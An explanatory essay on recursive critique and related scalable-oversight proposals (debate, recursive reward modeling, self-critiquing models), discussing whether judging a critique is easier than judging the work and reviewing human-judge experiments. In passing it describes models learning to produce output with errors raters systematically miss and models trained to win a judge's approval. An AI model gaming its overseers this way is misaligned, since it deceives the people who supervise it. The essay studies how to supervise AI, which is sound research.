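# Recursive critique as a scalable oversight method: is a critique easier to critique than the original output?

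## Background: supervising work that is hard to check

Recursive critique is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. A person or model criticises the work, another criticises that critique, and so on until a judge reaches a verdict based on the last critique. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and the verdict may help train the system that did the work. The method depends on the claim that assessing a critique is easier than assessing whatever it criticises.

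Suppose a model writes a ten-step proof. Step 2 introduces two numbers, x and y, which may be equal. Step 7 divides both sides of an equation by x − y. A critic reads the proof and objects that step 7 is invalid because x − y may be zero. A second critic, who has both the proof and the objection, reads steps 2 and 7, checks that nothing between them rules out x = y, and confirms the objection. The second critic only had to check one objection about a specific step, whereas the first had to search all ten steps for an error that might not have been there.

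### Training on human feedback

Developers of language models use human judgement in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them, which requires people who can do the task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people only have to score or compare the model's outputs. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. They use a reward model because people don't have time to rate every output that training generates. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described this as separating the "what" from the "how". The system learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and learns how to achieve it through the training algorithm.

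Someone who could not have written the ten-step proof can therefore still help train a model to write such proofs, if they can tell a sound proof from a broken one. But suppose the raters follow the first few steps carefully, skim the rest and miss the division in step 7. They then give the broken proof the same score as a sound one, the reward model learns to do the same, and nothing in training discourages the error. If broken proofs are also shorter or read more smoothly, training will favour them.

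OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives everyday examples of the problem. Few reviewers will catch all the bugs in a large program or all the false statements in a long essay, and models may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people systematically miss. Collecting more ratings tends to average out occasional oversights, such as when a tired rater misses something the next rater catches, but it doesn't correct an error that every rater misses.

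Leike and colleagues mention several kinds of work that are hard to evaluate, including technical material such as machine code, very complex objects such as a corporate computer network, and actions with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. Critiques look better suited to some of these than to others. A critic can point to a line of machine code for the judge to check. With the gene, the deciding evidence may not exist yet, so a critic can only offer a prediction.

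Research on ways around this difficulty is called scalable oversight. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) frame it as the problem of giving models effective feedback on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. They credit the problem to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016). In most proposals so far, AI systems help with the evaluation and a human keeps some part that humans can still do well, but the proposals differ on which part.

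### Levels of critique and the two hypotheses

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) put the recursive version in a testable form in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. The group, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu, released the paper in February 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They call the original output the response, and it includes the reasoning as well as the final answer. Critics need the reasoning because a bare conclusion such as "the theorem is true" gives them no steps to object to. Every level above the response is a critique of some order.

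| Level | What it assesses | In the proof example |
|---|---|---|
| Response | (nothing) | The ten-step proof |
| First-order critique | The response | Step 7 divides by x − y, which may be zero |
| Second-order critique | The first-order critique | Steps 2 to 6 never exclude x = y, so the objection stands |
| Third-order critique | The second-order critique | Step 4 does restrict x, but only to positive values, so the second critic was right |

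Unlike the simple example, the protocol of Wen and colleagues has every critic work on a pair of responses or critiques and also answer the original question. A first-order critic sees two responses to the question. A second-order critic sees the question, both responses and two first-order critiques of them, then writes a rationale and a new answer to the question.

Each level ends in an answer to the same question, so an experimenter can score all of the levels against one answer key. Under the written instructions, human critics can side with one of the two texts, accept both, or reject both and argue for a different answer, and they should concentrate on errors that affect the conclusion.

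The first hypothesis is that criticising a critique can be easier than writing it. Wen and colleagues base this on an older principle, that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. They reason that writing a critique is a kind of generation, so verifying the critique should be easier still. They give the example of a complicated mathematical proof, which is hard to review directly. Reviewing someone else's review of the proof is easier because that reviewer has already identified the key steps.

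The second hypothesis is that the relationship repeats. A critique of a critique of a critique would be easier still, and so on, so people who cannot assess a piece of work could manage some higher level of critique. For very capable systems, the method depends mostly on this second hypothesis, because the first alone would extend human supervision by only one step.

Neither hypothesis is obviously true, and the protocol gives each higher-order critic more to read, which counts against both. A second-order critic has four texts to consider besides the question, and a third-order critic has six. The task can only become easier if the critic can safely ignore most of that material. The wording of the claim also varies, from critique of critique "can be" easier in the abstract to the hypothesis that it "is" easier in the introduction. A handful of favourable tasks would establish the weaker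 claim, but a supervisor who wants to rely on the method for a new kind of task needs something closer to the stronger one.

Wen and colleagues compare the arrangement with decision-making in organisations, where managers evaluate their subordinates' assessments instead of reviewing the complex details themselves. Leike and colleagues had already used a similar analogy in 2018, describing a company in which each manager, up to the chief executive, evaluates only the people directly below, with help from other teams. They wrote that such a company can solve problems that no single person could solve or evaluate, provided every employee is very competent. The comparison helps readers picture the structure, but it is weak as evidence. Managers usually know which subordinates have been right before, and they find out later how the project went. A judge looking at a chain of critiques of one proof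 may not know which critics have been right before or find out later whether the proof was correct.

### Earlier proposals

The idea that critiques may themselves need critiquing predates this paper. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks. They cannot perform harder ones, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can judge the results. For tasks that are harder still, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to notice, so the system has to point them out. But a claimed flaw may itself be hard to judge, in which case someone has to point out what is wrong with the claim, and that reply may be hard to judge too.

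"AI safety via debate" proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, taking turns to make short statements, with one winner and one loser. The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. In one of the paper's thought experiments, the debaters argue about a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages and that the judge has never seen. One debater says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, and the other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands almost none of this, so the debaters have to keep going until they disagree about a single inference simple enough for the judge to check.

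In the 2018 scheme, an honest debater might need an exponential number of computational steps to make its case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

Debate resembles recursive critique in that both follow one line of objection deeper and leave the rest of the argument unexplored. But a debater has an incentive to win, whereas the critics in Wen and colleagues' protocol have no side to defend. The judge may reject both critics or accept a point on which they agree.

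Later in 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. A first assistant learns from ordinary human feedback on a task that people can evaluate. It then helps people evaluate a second system learning a harder task, and that system can help with a third. In their example, a model writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading whole novels is slow and expensive, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Criticism is only one of several kinds of help, although they suggest that one agent could propose a way of dividing up an evaluation while another criticises the proposal for what it leaves out. They acknowledged that any such chain raises the question of whether small mistakes by an early assistant grow into larger ones further along, or whether the training can be arranged to dampen them.

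Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to written critiques. They trained language models to point out flaws in summaries and showed the critiques to human evaluators. They also had people judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, which is in effect a one-word critique of the critique. They assume that evaluating the assisting task is simpler than evaluating the base task, which is the work the supervisor cares about, and they trace this assumption through debate and recursive reward modeling. In their example, verifying a bug in code is easier than finding it. They did not think this always holds, because evaluating a plan for climate change may require answering complicated economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

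An appendix to the same paper sorts the methods by what the human has to do. In a two-step debate about the proof, the person judges only whether the objection to step 7 is valid, and that judgment decides whether the proof is accepted. In two-step recursive reward modeling, the person judges the objection and then also grades the proof with the objection available. This takes more work, but the person may notice a problem that the critic did not raise. Saunders and colleagues also listed "critiquers of critiquers" as future work, meaning assistants that critique critiques and whose output humans evaluate.

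### Four meanings of "easier"

All of these proposals need one task to be easier than another, but "easier" does not have the same meaning in all of them. Leike and colleagues deliberately left the word open, allowing it to refer to labour, effort, the number of insights required, or difficulty in the formal sense of computational complexity theory. It helps to distinguish four meanings when reading the experiments.

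One sense of "easier" is that a task takes less time. If finding the error in step 7 takes half an hour and confirming it takes five minutes, confirming it is easier in this sense. Jan Leike relies on this sense in the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* when he compares the months of work that go into a machine-learning paper with the few hours a reviewer spends on it. However, only whoever does the later task saves time. Finding the error still takes half an hour, so the chain as a whole saves people time only if a machine finds it.

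"Easier" can also mean that equally skilled people judge more accurately. To test this, one could give a proof alone to one group and the same proof with its critiques to another group equally good at mathematics, then compare how often each group is right about the proof. The second group benefits from work others have already done, so a fair comparison would allow the first group the same total effort, for instance by pooling several of its members' independent judgements.

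A third meaning of "easier" is that the task requires less expertise. Someone who could never have found the division by zero may be able to see it once a critic points it out. Leike and colleagues rely on this meaning when they say that most educated people could do the assistants' work on the fantasy novel. This meaning probably matters most for supervising systems that are more skilled than any available human judge.

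The last, needing less training data, applies to models. Irving and colleagues expected to train a model to stand in for the human judge in most debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and concluded that this model could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. For the proof, this would mean comparing how many labelled examples a model needs to tell valid objections from invalid ones with how many it needs to tell sound proofs from broken ones.

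A task can be easier in one of these ways and harder in another. A reader who knows little mathematics might approve the objection to step 7 within a minute because it sounds authoritative. The same reader would approve a bad objection just as quickly, so they save time but judge less accurately.

The studies measure different things. In their experiments on people critiquing other people's work, Wen and colleagues recorded accuracy and completion time for annotators of similar ability. They also asked the annotators to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, which measures how easy a task feels, though people can be confident and wrong. When the same annotators reviewed AI output, the researchers chose tasks on which the models did better than the annotators, which comes closer to the question of expertise. Saunders and colleagues mainly counted how many flaws people found with and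 without a model's critiques. This measures how much a critique helps, and only indirectly how hard a critique is to judge.

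## Why checking a stated flaw can take less work than finding one

The second critic of the ten-step proof had much less to examine than the first, because the objection to step 7 was a stated flaw, meaning a specific error at a specific place. This difference is the main reason to expect the second critique to take less work.

### A wrong digit and a broken clause

The difference between checking a stated flaw and finding one is easiest to see in four synthetic tasks that Saunders and colleagues used alongside their work on summaries. The tasks are simple enough for a program to check both the answers and the critiques. In one of them, a model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique names a wrong digit and gives the correct one. For example, the model answers 1505629 for 505579 + 900050, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

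Someone who doesn't know where the error is will add the columns one at a time. If they start from the right, they work through five correct columns before they reach the wrong one. Someone who has the critique can go straight to the sixth column, where 5 + 9 makes 14. They also need to check whether the fifth column carries a 1, and it can't, because both its digits are 0. The sixth digit should therefore be 4, and the critique is right. With hundred-digit numbers, the search could take a hundred columns, while the check would usually take two or three.

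The check can take more work, though. If the digits in the fifth column had added up to 9, a 1 carried from the fourth column would have changed the result, so the checker would have had to look there too. With a long run of such columns, the checker would have had to go back to the right-hand end. An error can appear in one place while the facts that make it an error are somewhere else. For the same reason, the second critic of the ten-step proof had to look through everything between steps 2 and 7.

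Another task is a logic problem called 3-SAT. The formula has variables that can each be true or false, arranged in clauses of three. The clause (¬g ∨ f ∨ a) means "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and a set of values satisfies it if at least one of the three parts holds. The model has to choose values that satisfy every clause. The example has nine variables, which allows 512 combinations, and every extra variable doubles that number. The model's answer makes g true and both f and a false. The critique names the clause (¬g ∨ f ∨ a), and anyone can confirm the flaw by checking that these three values make all three parts fail.

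Suppose the formula had 1,000 clauses. To solve it, the model would have to search an enormous number of combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large formula. A critic of a proposed solution would read up to 1,000 clauses to find one that fails, and a second critic could check that critique by reading only the clause it names. Once a critique comes down to a single simple fact, further levels of critique can only repeat the check. A third critic would save no work, because checking the second critic's verdict takes the same three look-ups.

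Saunders and colleagues chose these tasks partly because critiques of the answers are easier to evaluate than the answers, so the tasks illustrate the saving but can't show how common it is. One of the experiments suggests how much an easy check can help. The researchers compared two ways of picking the better of two answers from a model. The first used the model's own score for whether an answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model criticised each answer and the program decided whether the critique was valid. Using checked critiques led to better choices on addition and on a set of reading-comprehension questions, while using the model's own scores worked better on 3-SAT. Saunders and colleagues suspect that critiques gained from the program's help, since the model could try out objections it had little confidence in and the program would reject the bad ones. They consider this a real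 advantage of having a human do the checking, provided the check is simple.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two inputs by a simple logical rule. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The judge reads 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates, and one more bit if the circuit is twice as large.

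This bound covers only what the judge reads. Alice still writes a million values, and Bob still has to find the wrong one. The result also depends on each step either following from its inputs or not, with nothing in between. Computer programs and fully detailed proofs come close to meeting that condition, but an economic forecast doesn't.

### When the critic reports no flaw

If Bob accepts Alice's computation, the judge sides with Alice without checking any of it. This is safe because Bob loses by accepting, and the protocol assumes that he wants to win and can find any wrong gate. He therefore accepts only if there is no wrong gate. When an ordinary critic reports no flaw, that is much weaker evidence that the output has none.

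Suppose the first critic of the ten-step proof writes, "I went through every step and found no errors." A critic who only skimmed the proof could write the same sentence as a careful one. Because it doesn't point to a particular step, the second critic can only check it by reading all ten, which repeats the first critic's work. A false report of no errors is therefore as hard to catch as the errors themselves, whereas a false claim of an error at step 7 is easy to catch.

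A second level of critique is therefore much better at removing false alarms than at recovering errors the first critic missed. The second critic can still find some of those errors by making a fresh search of the original output, but this is no easier than a first-order critique, and several first-order critics might achieve the same thing.

No-flaw verdicts can be unreliable. When Saunders and colleagues studied summaries written by a model, labelers working alone found nothing to criticise in 46% of them, compared with 22% for labelers who also saw eight critiques written by the model. Some of the additional criticisms were minor, but the labelers working alone had probably missed flaws in many of the summaries they didn't criticise.

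This limitation is likely to matter more as models improve. In the same study, labelers found no flaw in less than 15% of the weakest models' answers and more than 30% of the strongest models'. If critics report no flaw more often, the second critic will have fewer stated flaws to check and will more often have to search for flaws.

Some critiques fall between a stated flaw and a no-flaw verdict in how much work they take to check. In a third synthetic task, the model puts a list of words in alphabetical order. The checker can test a claim that two neighbouring words are the wrong way round by looking at just those two words, but has to search the list to test a claim that a word is missing. Most of the model's critiques of summaries were also about missing information. Confirming an omission takes little work when the summary is a paragraph long, but it would take much longer to confirm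 that a plan of several hundred pages never deals with a particular risk.

A critic may also believe that something is wrong without being able to explain what. Saunders and colleagues compare this to telling cats from dogs, which people do at a glance, although they may struggle to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat rather than a dog. If a critic can report only that a proof looks wrong, the next critic still has to search the whole proof, just as if the first had reported no flaw.

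One remedy is to have the first critic write a line for each step explaining why it holds, so that anyone who disagrees has a specific line to dispute. Someone must still read those lines, but they may be easier to read than the proof. Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on the response. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike imagines a model that writes code relying on its "intuition" that some number is prime, without offering any evidence. An assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and the supervisor can then reject the code without knowing whether the number is prime. The drawback is that the supervisor also rejects good code whenever the model was right but couldn't show why.

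### Judging whether a flaw matters

A second critic may confirm that a flaw exists without knowing how much it matters to the response. For example, a proof that divides by x − y contains an error if x can equal y. If the theorem is obvious when x = y, the author can repair the proof by adding a line about that case. But x = y may be the hardest case, and the proof has skipped it. The critic needs only school algebra to confirm that the division is invalid, but has to understand the theorem to judge how serious the error is.

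Saunders and colleagues found signs of this problem even with short summaries. Labelers ranking critiques by helpfulness agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked the answers. If critiques were generally easier to judge than answers, we would expect labelers to agree about them more often. Agreement is only a rough measure of difficulty, but this result counts against the simple version of the claim.

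They also found that some of the model's critiques that labelers adopted were unimportant or nit-picking. In one of the randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix, a model summarised a politician's reasons for taking a narrower view of human rights. All five critiques shown are about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and the labeler marked three of them as helpful. They identify a real mistake, but they don't help someone decide whether the summary gives the politician's reasons correctly.

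A training signal that depends on such critiques can be less accurate than one based on direct scoring. Saunders and colleagues tested how often a model could pick out the honest summary from pairs in which labelers had written one honest summary and one deliberately misleading one. In one version, the model scored each summary directly for whether it contained a flaw. In the other, it wrote several critiques of each summary, and the researchers judged the summary by the critique that the model scored as most helpful. The critique method improved with more critiques, but it never matched direct scoring and seemed to level off below it. Saunders and colleagues think the scores may have favoured nit-picking over serious objections, and they had no model trained to judge severity. They also expect critiques to be more useful on tasks where people find direct judgement harder.

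The second critic has to judge both whether a critique is true and whether the flaw it describes matters, which take different abilities. Whether the critique is true may depend on one part of the response, but whether the flaw matters can depend on the whole response. If the task already determines which flaws matter, as in addition, where one wrong digit makes the sum wrong, the critic only has to check whether the critique is true.

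### The analogy with complexity theory

The debate proposal included a formal argument that this reduction in work can continue over many levels. The argument uses complexity theory, which classifies questions by how much computing they require. The class P contains yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. P roughly represents the questions that computers can feasibly answer.

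NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution is one of these questions, because the solution itself is the proof. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and all of them are also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some questions in NP are not in P and that some answers are much harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved it.

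Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, and allowed the models unlimited computing power. On its own, H can answer questions in P. If a model supplies a response and H only checks it, H can handle questions in NP. Adding a critic changes the question to whether there is a response that H accepts for every possible critique. "There is" (∃) and "for every" (∀) are called quantifiers, and each further critic adds one.

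| Texts the judge receives | Question the chain settles | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| A response x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Also a critique y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Also a second-order critique z | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P |
| A number of texts that grows polynomially with the question | ∃ and ∀ alternating throughout | PSPACE |

The fourth row means "there is a response such that, for every critique of it, there is a second-order critique that convinces the judge to keep the response." The classes with a fixed number of quantifiers form the polynomial hierarchy. All of them are contained in PSPACE, the set of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues show that a debate of polynomial length can answer any question in PSPACE, given the right judge program and perfect play.

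Saunders and colleagues place imitating human demonstrations at level zero of this hierarchy, training on human evaluations at level one, and two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modeling at level two. Level three would need assistants that critique critiques.

The hierarchy also gives a precise sense in which later critiques are easier. Each text removes a quantifier, so each writer faces a question at a lower level than the previous writer did. The question in the fourth row has three quantifiers at first. Once the response exists, two remain, and the question is whether every critique of it has a good reply. Once the critique exists, one remains, and the question is whether this critique has a good reply. Once the reply exists, H can decide.

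But this is true by construction, because the analogy begins with a judge who can decide the final question and then adds harder questions in front of it. It illustrates an ideal case of Wen and colleagues' second hypothesis, that each further level is easier. A real chain of critiques about an essay or a software project may not end with something the judge can decide.

Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers shows how a chain of critiques can narrow a dispute. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims there is one prime from 8 to 11 and there are two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the latter claim. She divides those two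 into one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob challenges the last claim, and Alice has to say that either 14 or 15 is prime, which the judge can check without help.

Apart from that last check, the judge only has to add two small counts each round and make sure they match the previous claim. Doubling the range adds one more round. Bob's job is far harder because he has to know which half contains the false count each time. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob could not have won, since she could have divided any range honestly down to a single number. The judge would have accepted her total after seeing only one series of divisions.

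Brown-Cohen and Irving's group extended this result in 2026, showing that a debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly while the judge reads only a logarithmic number of bits. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE because the computer may also use a fixed block of advice for each question length. As with the circuit, they assume debaters of unlimited ability.

These arguments require the best possible play at every level. "For every critique" in the formula covers every critique anyone could write, but a real chain contains only the one that a particular critic wrote. If Bob can't tell which half contains the false count, Alice's claim of seven primes goes unrefuted. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go, in which a novice can count the score to see who won and so learn something about which opening move was better. That only works if both players are strong,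 because a game between two beginners is very weak evidence about the best opening move.

Where the chain of critiques ends can change the verdict. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge would choose Alaska if the debate stopped at Alice's objection, but would go back to Bali after hearing Bob's reply. The researchers therefore end the debate when a debater resigns, no longer expecting to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels able to decide. A chain with a fixed number of critiques has no such rule and may stop one reply too early.

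The judge also has to be able to check the last step. That is easy for a prime below 16, but when a human judges ordinary prose, nobody can prove in advance that the disagreement will shrink to something the judge understands. Irving and colleagues describe the comparisons with complexity classes only as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

The recursive protocol of Wen and colleagues also departs from the analogy because its critics have no side to defend. In debate, the quantifiers alternate because the debaters want opposite verdicts, and the reasoning about quantifiers doesn't carry over without that opposition.

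### Is evaluation easier than generation?

The first hypothesis of Wen and colleagues rests on the premise that judging work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defends this premise as a general principle with examples from many areas. Most people who watch football can tell which team is ahead, but very few could play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies assess their staff with far less effort than the staff put into their work, and he argues that if the results were essentially random, companies that skipped assessments would have a competitive advantage.

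Wei gives similar examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, including sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but little time to check. He also argues that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works is quick. That is reasonable for what a user can see, but opening a few pages wouldn't reveal that the site stores passwords insecurely.

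Leike's most detailed evidence is his comparison of writing and reviewing machine-learning papers. For the conference NeurIPS, he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews together take about 12. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree about 63% of the time, because both would reject most of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since both could overlook the same flaw. The 77% figure supports the view that short reviews carry some information about a paper, but not the stronger claim that reviewers can tell good research from bad.

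Leike names several exceptions to the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a scribble is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. He expects work designed to deceive the evaluator to be harder to judge than honest work. He also thinks that if reviewers can't run a program because it may be dangerous, writing a new one might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in the old one.

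Complexity theory is weaker evidence than it seems that checking is easier than generating. By definition, NP contains only questions whose positive answers are easy to check, so it can't show that most questions are like that. For some tasks, generating is clearly easier. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A supervisor can avoid part of this problem by accepting only programs that obviously stop and sending back the rest. The same policy would work for critiques if judges discarded any objection they couldn't follow, though they would also discard some correct ones.

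In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the premise using everyday examples. He is replying to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the debate proposal, who in Wentworth's account believes that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, desk, refrigerator or water bottle, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be, in ways he would gladly have paid to avoid. He bought these products anyway because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects the same when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems, since the people delegating won't know what to look for.

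One participant in the discussion below the essay adds cases where the buyer can't define success. Nobody can write a formal test for whether a refrigerator best serves a particular person's long-term values. Someone who receives a large piece of C code from a contractor could in theory verify it formally, but stating precisely what the code should do may take as much work as writing it.

Other participants defend the premise. One points out that almost any product would look improvable after enough research, but a buyer has limited time and can still be better off for having bought it. On this view, the relevant comparison is between judging something and making something equally good, and few people could build a better refrigerator than the one they own. Another notes that "choose the best refrigerator" isn't a computational problem until someone defines "best", so complexity classes can't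 settle the argument for either side. A third distinguishes work the reviewer can't follow, which the reviewer can reject, from work with a hidden fault that the reviewer confidently approves. Only the second is dangerous, and this participant expects it to be rare when the reviewer is good. Wentworth uses the household examples to argue that it is common.

Wentworth's main difficulty, that buyers don't know where to look, applies less to critiques, because a critic who states a flaw tells them where to look. Leike makes the narrower claim that a stated flaw is easier to check than to find in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, again with the example of bugs in code. Software even allows an independent test, since someone who claims to have found a security hole can try to break in through it. The narrower claim can be true even if people are poor judges of whole products.

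It doesn't answer all of Wentworth's objections. A product that no reviewer has complained about is like a response with a no-flaw verdict. And a buyer who doesn't know what they want can confirm a fault without knowing how much it should count. Wentworth considered the poor performance of single-hose portable air conditioners a serious fault, and he and Christiano had already argued at length about how bad it was, even though both knew exactly what the alleged fault was.

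Wentworth is especially sceptical of adding more levels. He considers Christiano's HCH scheme, in which a person splits a problem into parts and delegates them to AI systems, which split and delegate their own parts in turn. Repeating the delegation makes sense if it works, but if the person delegating usually doesn't know what to check, every level repeats the same mistake. A chain of critiques could go either way, depending on what each critic hands to the next. A critic who hands over a smaller claim, as Alice does each time she divides her range, leaves the next critic less to understand. If a critic hands over only an opinion about whether the work is good, the next critic still doesn't know what to check, just as Wentworth didn't when he bought his refrigerator.

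## Weaker judges reviewing a stronger model's work

Scalable oversight has to succeed even when the judge could not have done the work as well as the system that did it. Wen and colleagues tested this case by giving annotators questions that a language model answered more accurately than the annotators did.

### People judging a model that outscored them

The researchers used two kinds of multiple-choice question. The mathematics questions were the last two in Chinese high-school exams, where later questions are harder. The English questions tested reading comprehension and came from TEM4, an exam for university students of English. Two Qwen2.5 models answered the questions, one with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 72 billion.

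Each model answered the questions, criticised its own responses and then criticised those critiques. People then took over at different levels. Under the protocol, they read two texts from every level below, all written by the model.

| Questions and model | What people did | Human accuracy (%) | Model's accuracy one level below (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Answered alone | 43.75 | – | 23.2 |
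| Mathematics, 7B | First-order critique | 53.12 | 46.09 | 22.9 |
| | Second-order | 56.25 | 47.66 | 23.9 |
| | Third-order | 54.69 | 50.78 | 16.6 |
| Mathematics, 72B | First-order critique | 68.75 | 63.28 | 25.4 |
| | Second-order | 70.31 | 61.72 | 21.3 |
| | Third-order | 65.62 | 64.06 | 22.9 |
| English | Answered alone | 34.38 | – | 22.4 |
| English, 7B | First-order critique | 59.38 | 52.34 | 17.6 |
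| | Second-order | 67.19 | 61.72 | 18.1 |
| | Third-order | 64.06 | 64.84 | 16.5 |
| English, 72B | First-order critique | 67.19 | 65.62 | 16.6 |
| | Second-order | 64.06 | 65.62 | 15.5 |
| | Third-order | 71.88 | 67.97 | 16.9 |

A person who picked one of the two latest texts at random and copied its answer would, on average, match the model's accuracy one level below. People beat that accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons, by up to 8.6 percentage points, but fell slightly short of it in the other two. Wen and colleagues still describe the human advantage as consistent.

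Most of the improvement came with the first critique. On the mathematics questions, people scored 43.75% alone and 68.75% when they could read the larger model's responses. But copying one of those responses would have given them about 63%, so their own judgement added only five or six points of the 25-point gain. On the English questions with the larger model, their judgement added less than two points of a 33-point gain.

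Accuracy didn't rise steadily after that. With the larger model's mathematics, it went from 68.75% to 70.31% and then down to 65.62%. The human scores are all consistent with a set of 64 questions, which would make these 44, 45 and 42 correct answers. Each score has a standard error of about six points, so chance could easily produce these differences. The third-order score was below the second-order score in three of the four series. These results are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from extra levels, but they don't support the hypothesis that each level is easier than the one before.

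It also matters whether a human critic does better than another call to the model. In mathematics, people were five to seven points more accurate than the model at both first-order and second-order critique. In English, they were ahead in two cases and behind in two. The case for involving a person was therefore clearer in mathematics, even though these people would have got more than half the questions wrong on their own. Wen and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a majority vote among lower-level judgments requiring the same total effort, so it is unclear how much of any second-order gain came simply from having more opinions.

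Recursive critique looks better when measured by time and confidence than by accuracy. People spent about 22 minutes answering an English question alone and 15 to 18 minutes critiquing. Mathematics took 21 to 25 minutes in every condition except one. Among people reviewing the smaller model's mathematics, confidence on a five-point scale rose from 2.6 for first-order critiques to 3.2 for second-order ones, while accuracy rose by only three percentage points. A supervisor who judged the method by how manageable the task felt would probably overestimate how well it works.

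Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons why the method might work. Higher-order critics can focus on general principles instead of details, each critique gives the next reader a structure to build on, and people tend to be better at comparing two things than at judging one alone. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The third would fit the early gain, because people already compare two texts at the first critique, so further levels don't add that advantage again.

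### The questions the experiment left out

Wen and colleagues removed questions that the models always got right or always got wrong, because they considered the outputs too uniform to test recursive criticism. This is a reasonable way to get informative data from a small experiment, but it excludes the errors that models make consistently, which oversight most needs to catch.

Suppose a model is right about a question half the time. If it answers twice independently, at least one response will be correct in three cases out of four, and in half of all cases a critic will see one correct response and one wrong one. The disagreement gives the critic a reason to look closely. If the model is always wrong, both responses will be wrong and may not disagree. A model that never checks whether x can equal y would make the same invalid division in every version of the ten-step proof, and its own critiques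 would probably miss the error. The filter excludes cases like this, which repeated sampling doesn't expose.

Removing the questions that the model always got right gave people fewer chances to reject a correct answer, which is one way a weak judge can do harm. The results therefore apply to questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and provide little evidence about how people would do when it is reliably right or reliably wrong.

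The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. They also hadn't been trained to persuade a judge, so the annotators faced ordinary mistakes. Flaws might be harder to detect in critiques from a model that had learned to win approval.

### AI critiques as help for human reviewers

Two earlier OpenAI projects studied how people use a model's critiques. Both mainly tested first-order critique, but the reviewers also had to decide which of the model's objections to believe, so the results provide some evidence about second-order critique too.

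In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage. Those who saw eight critiques from a model listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, though labelers also found more serious ones. Labelers who saw critiques took slightly longer, mainly because they had more flaws to write down.

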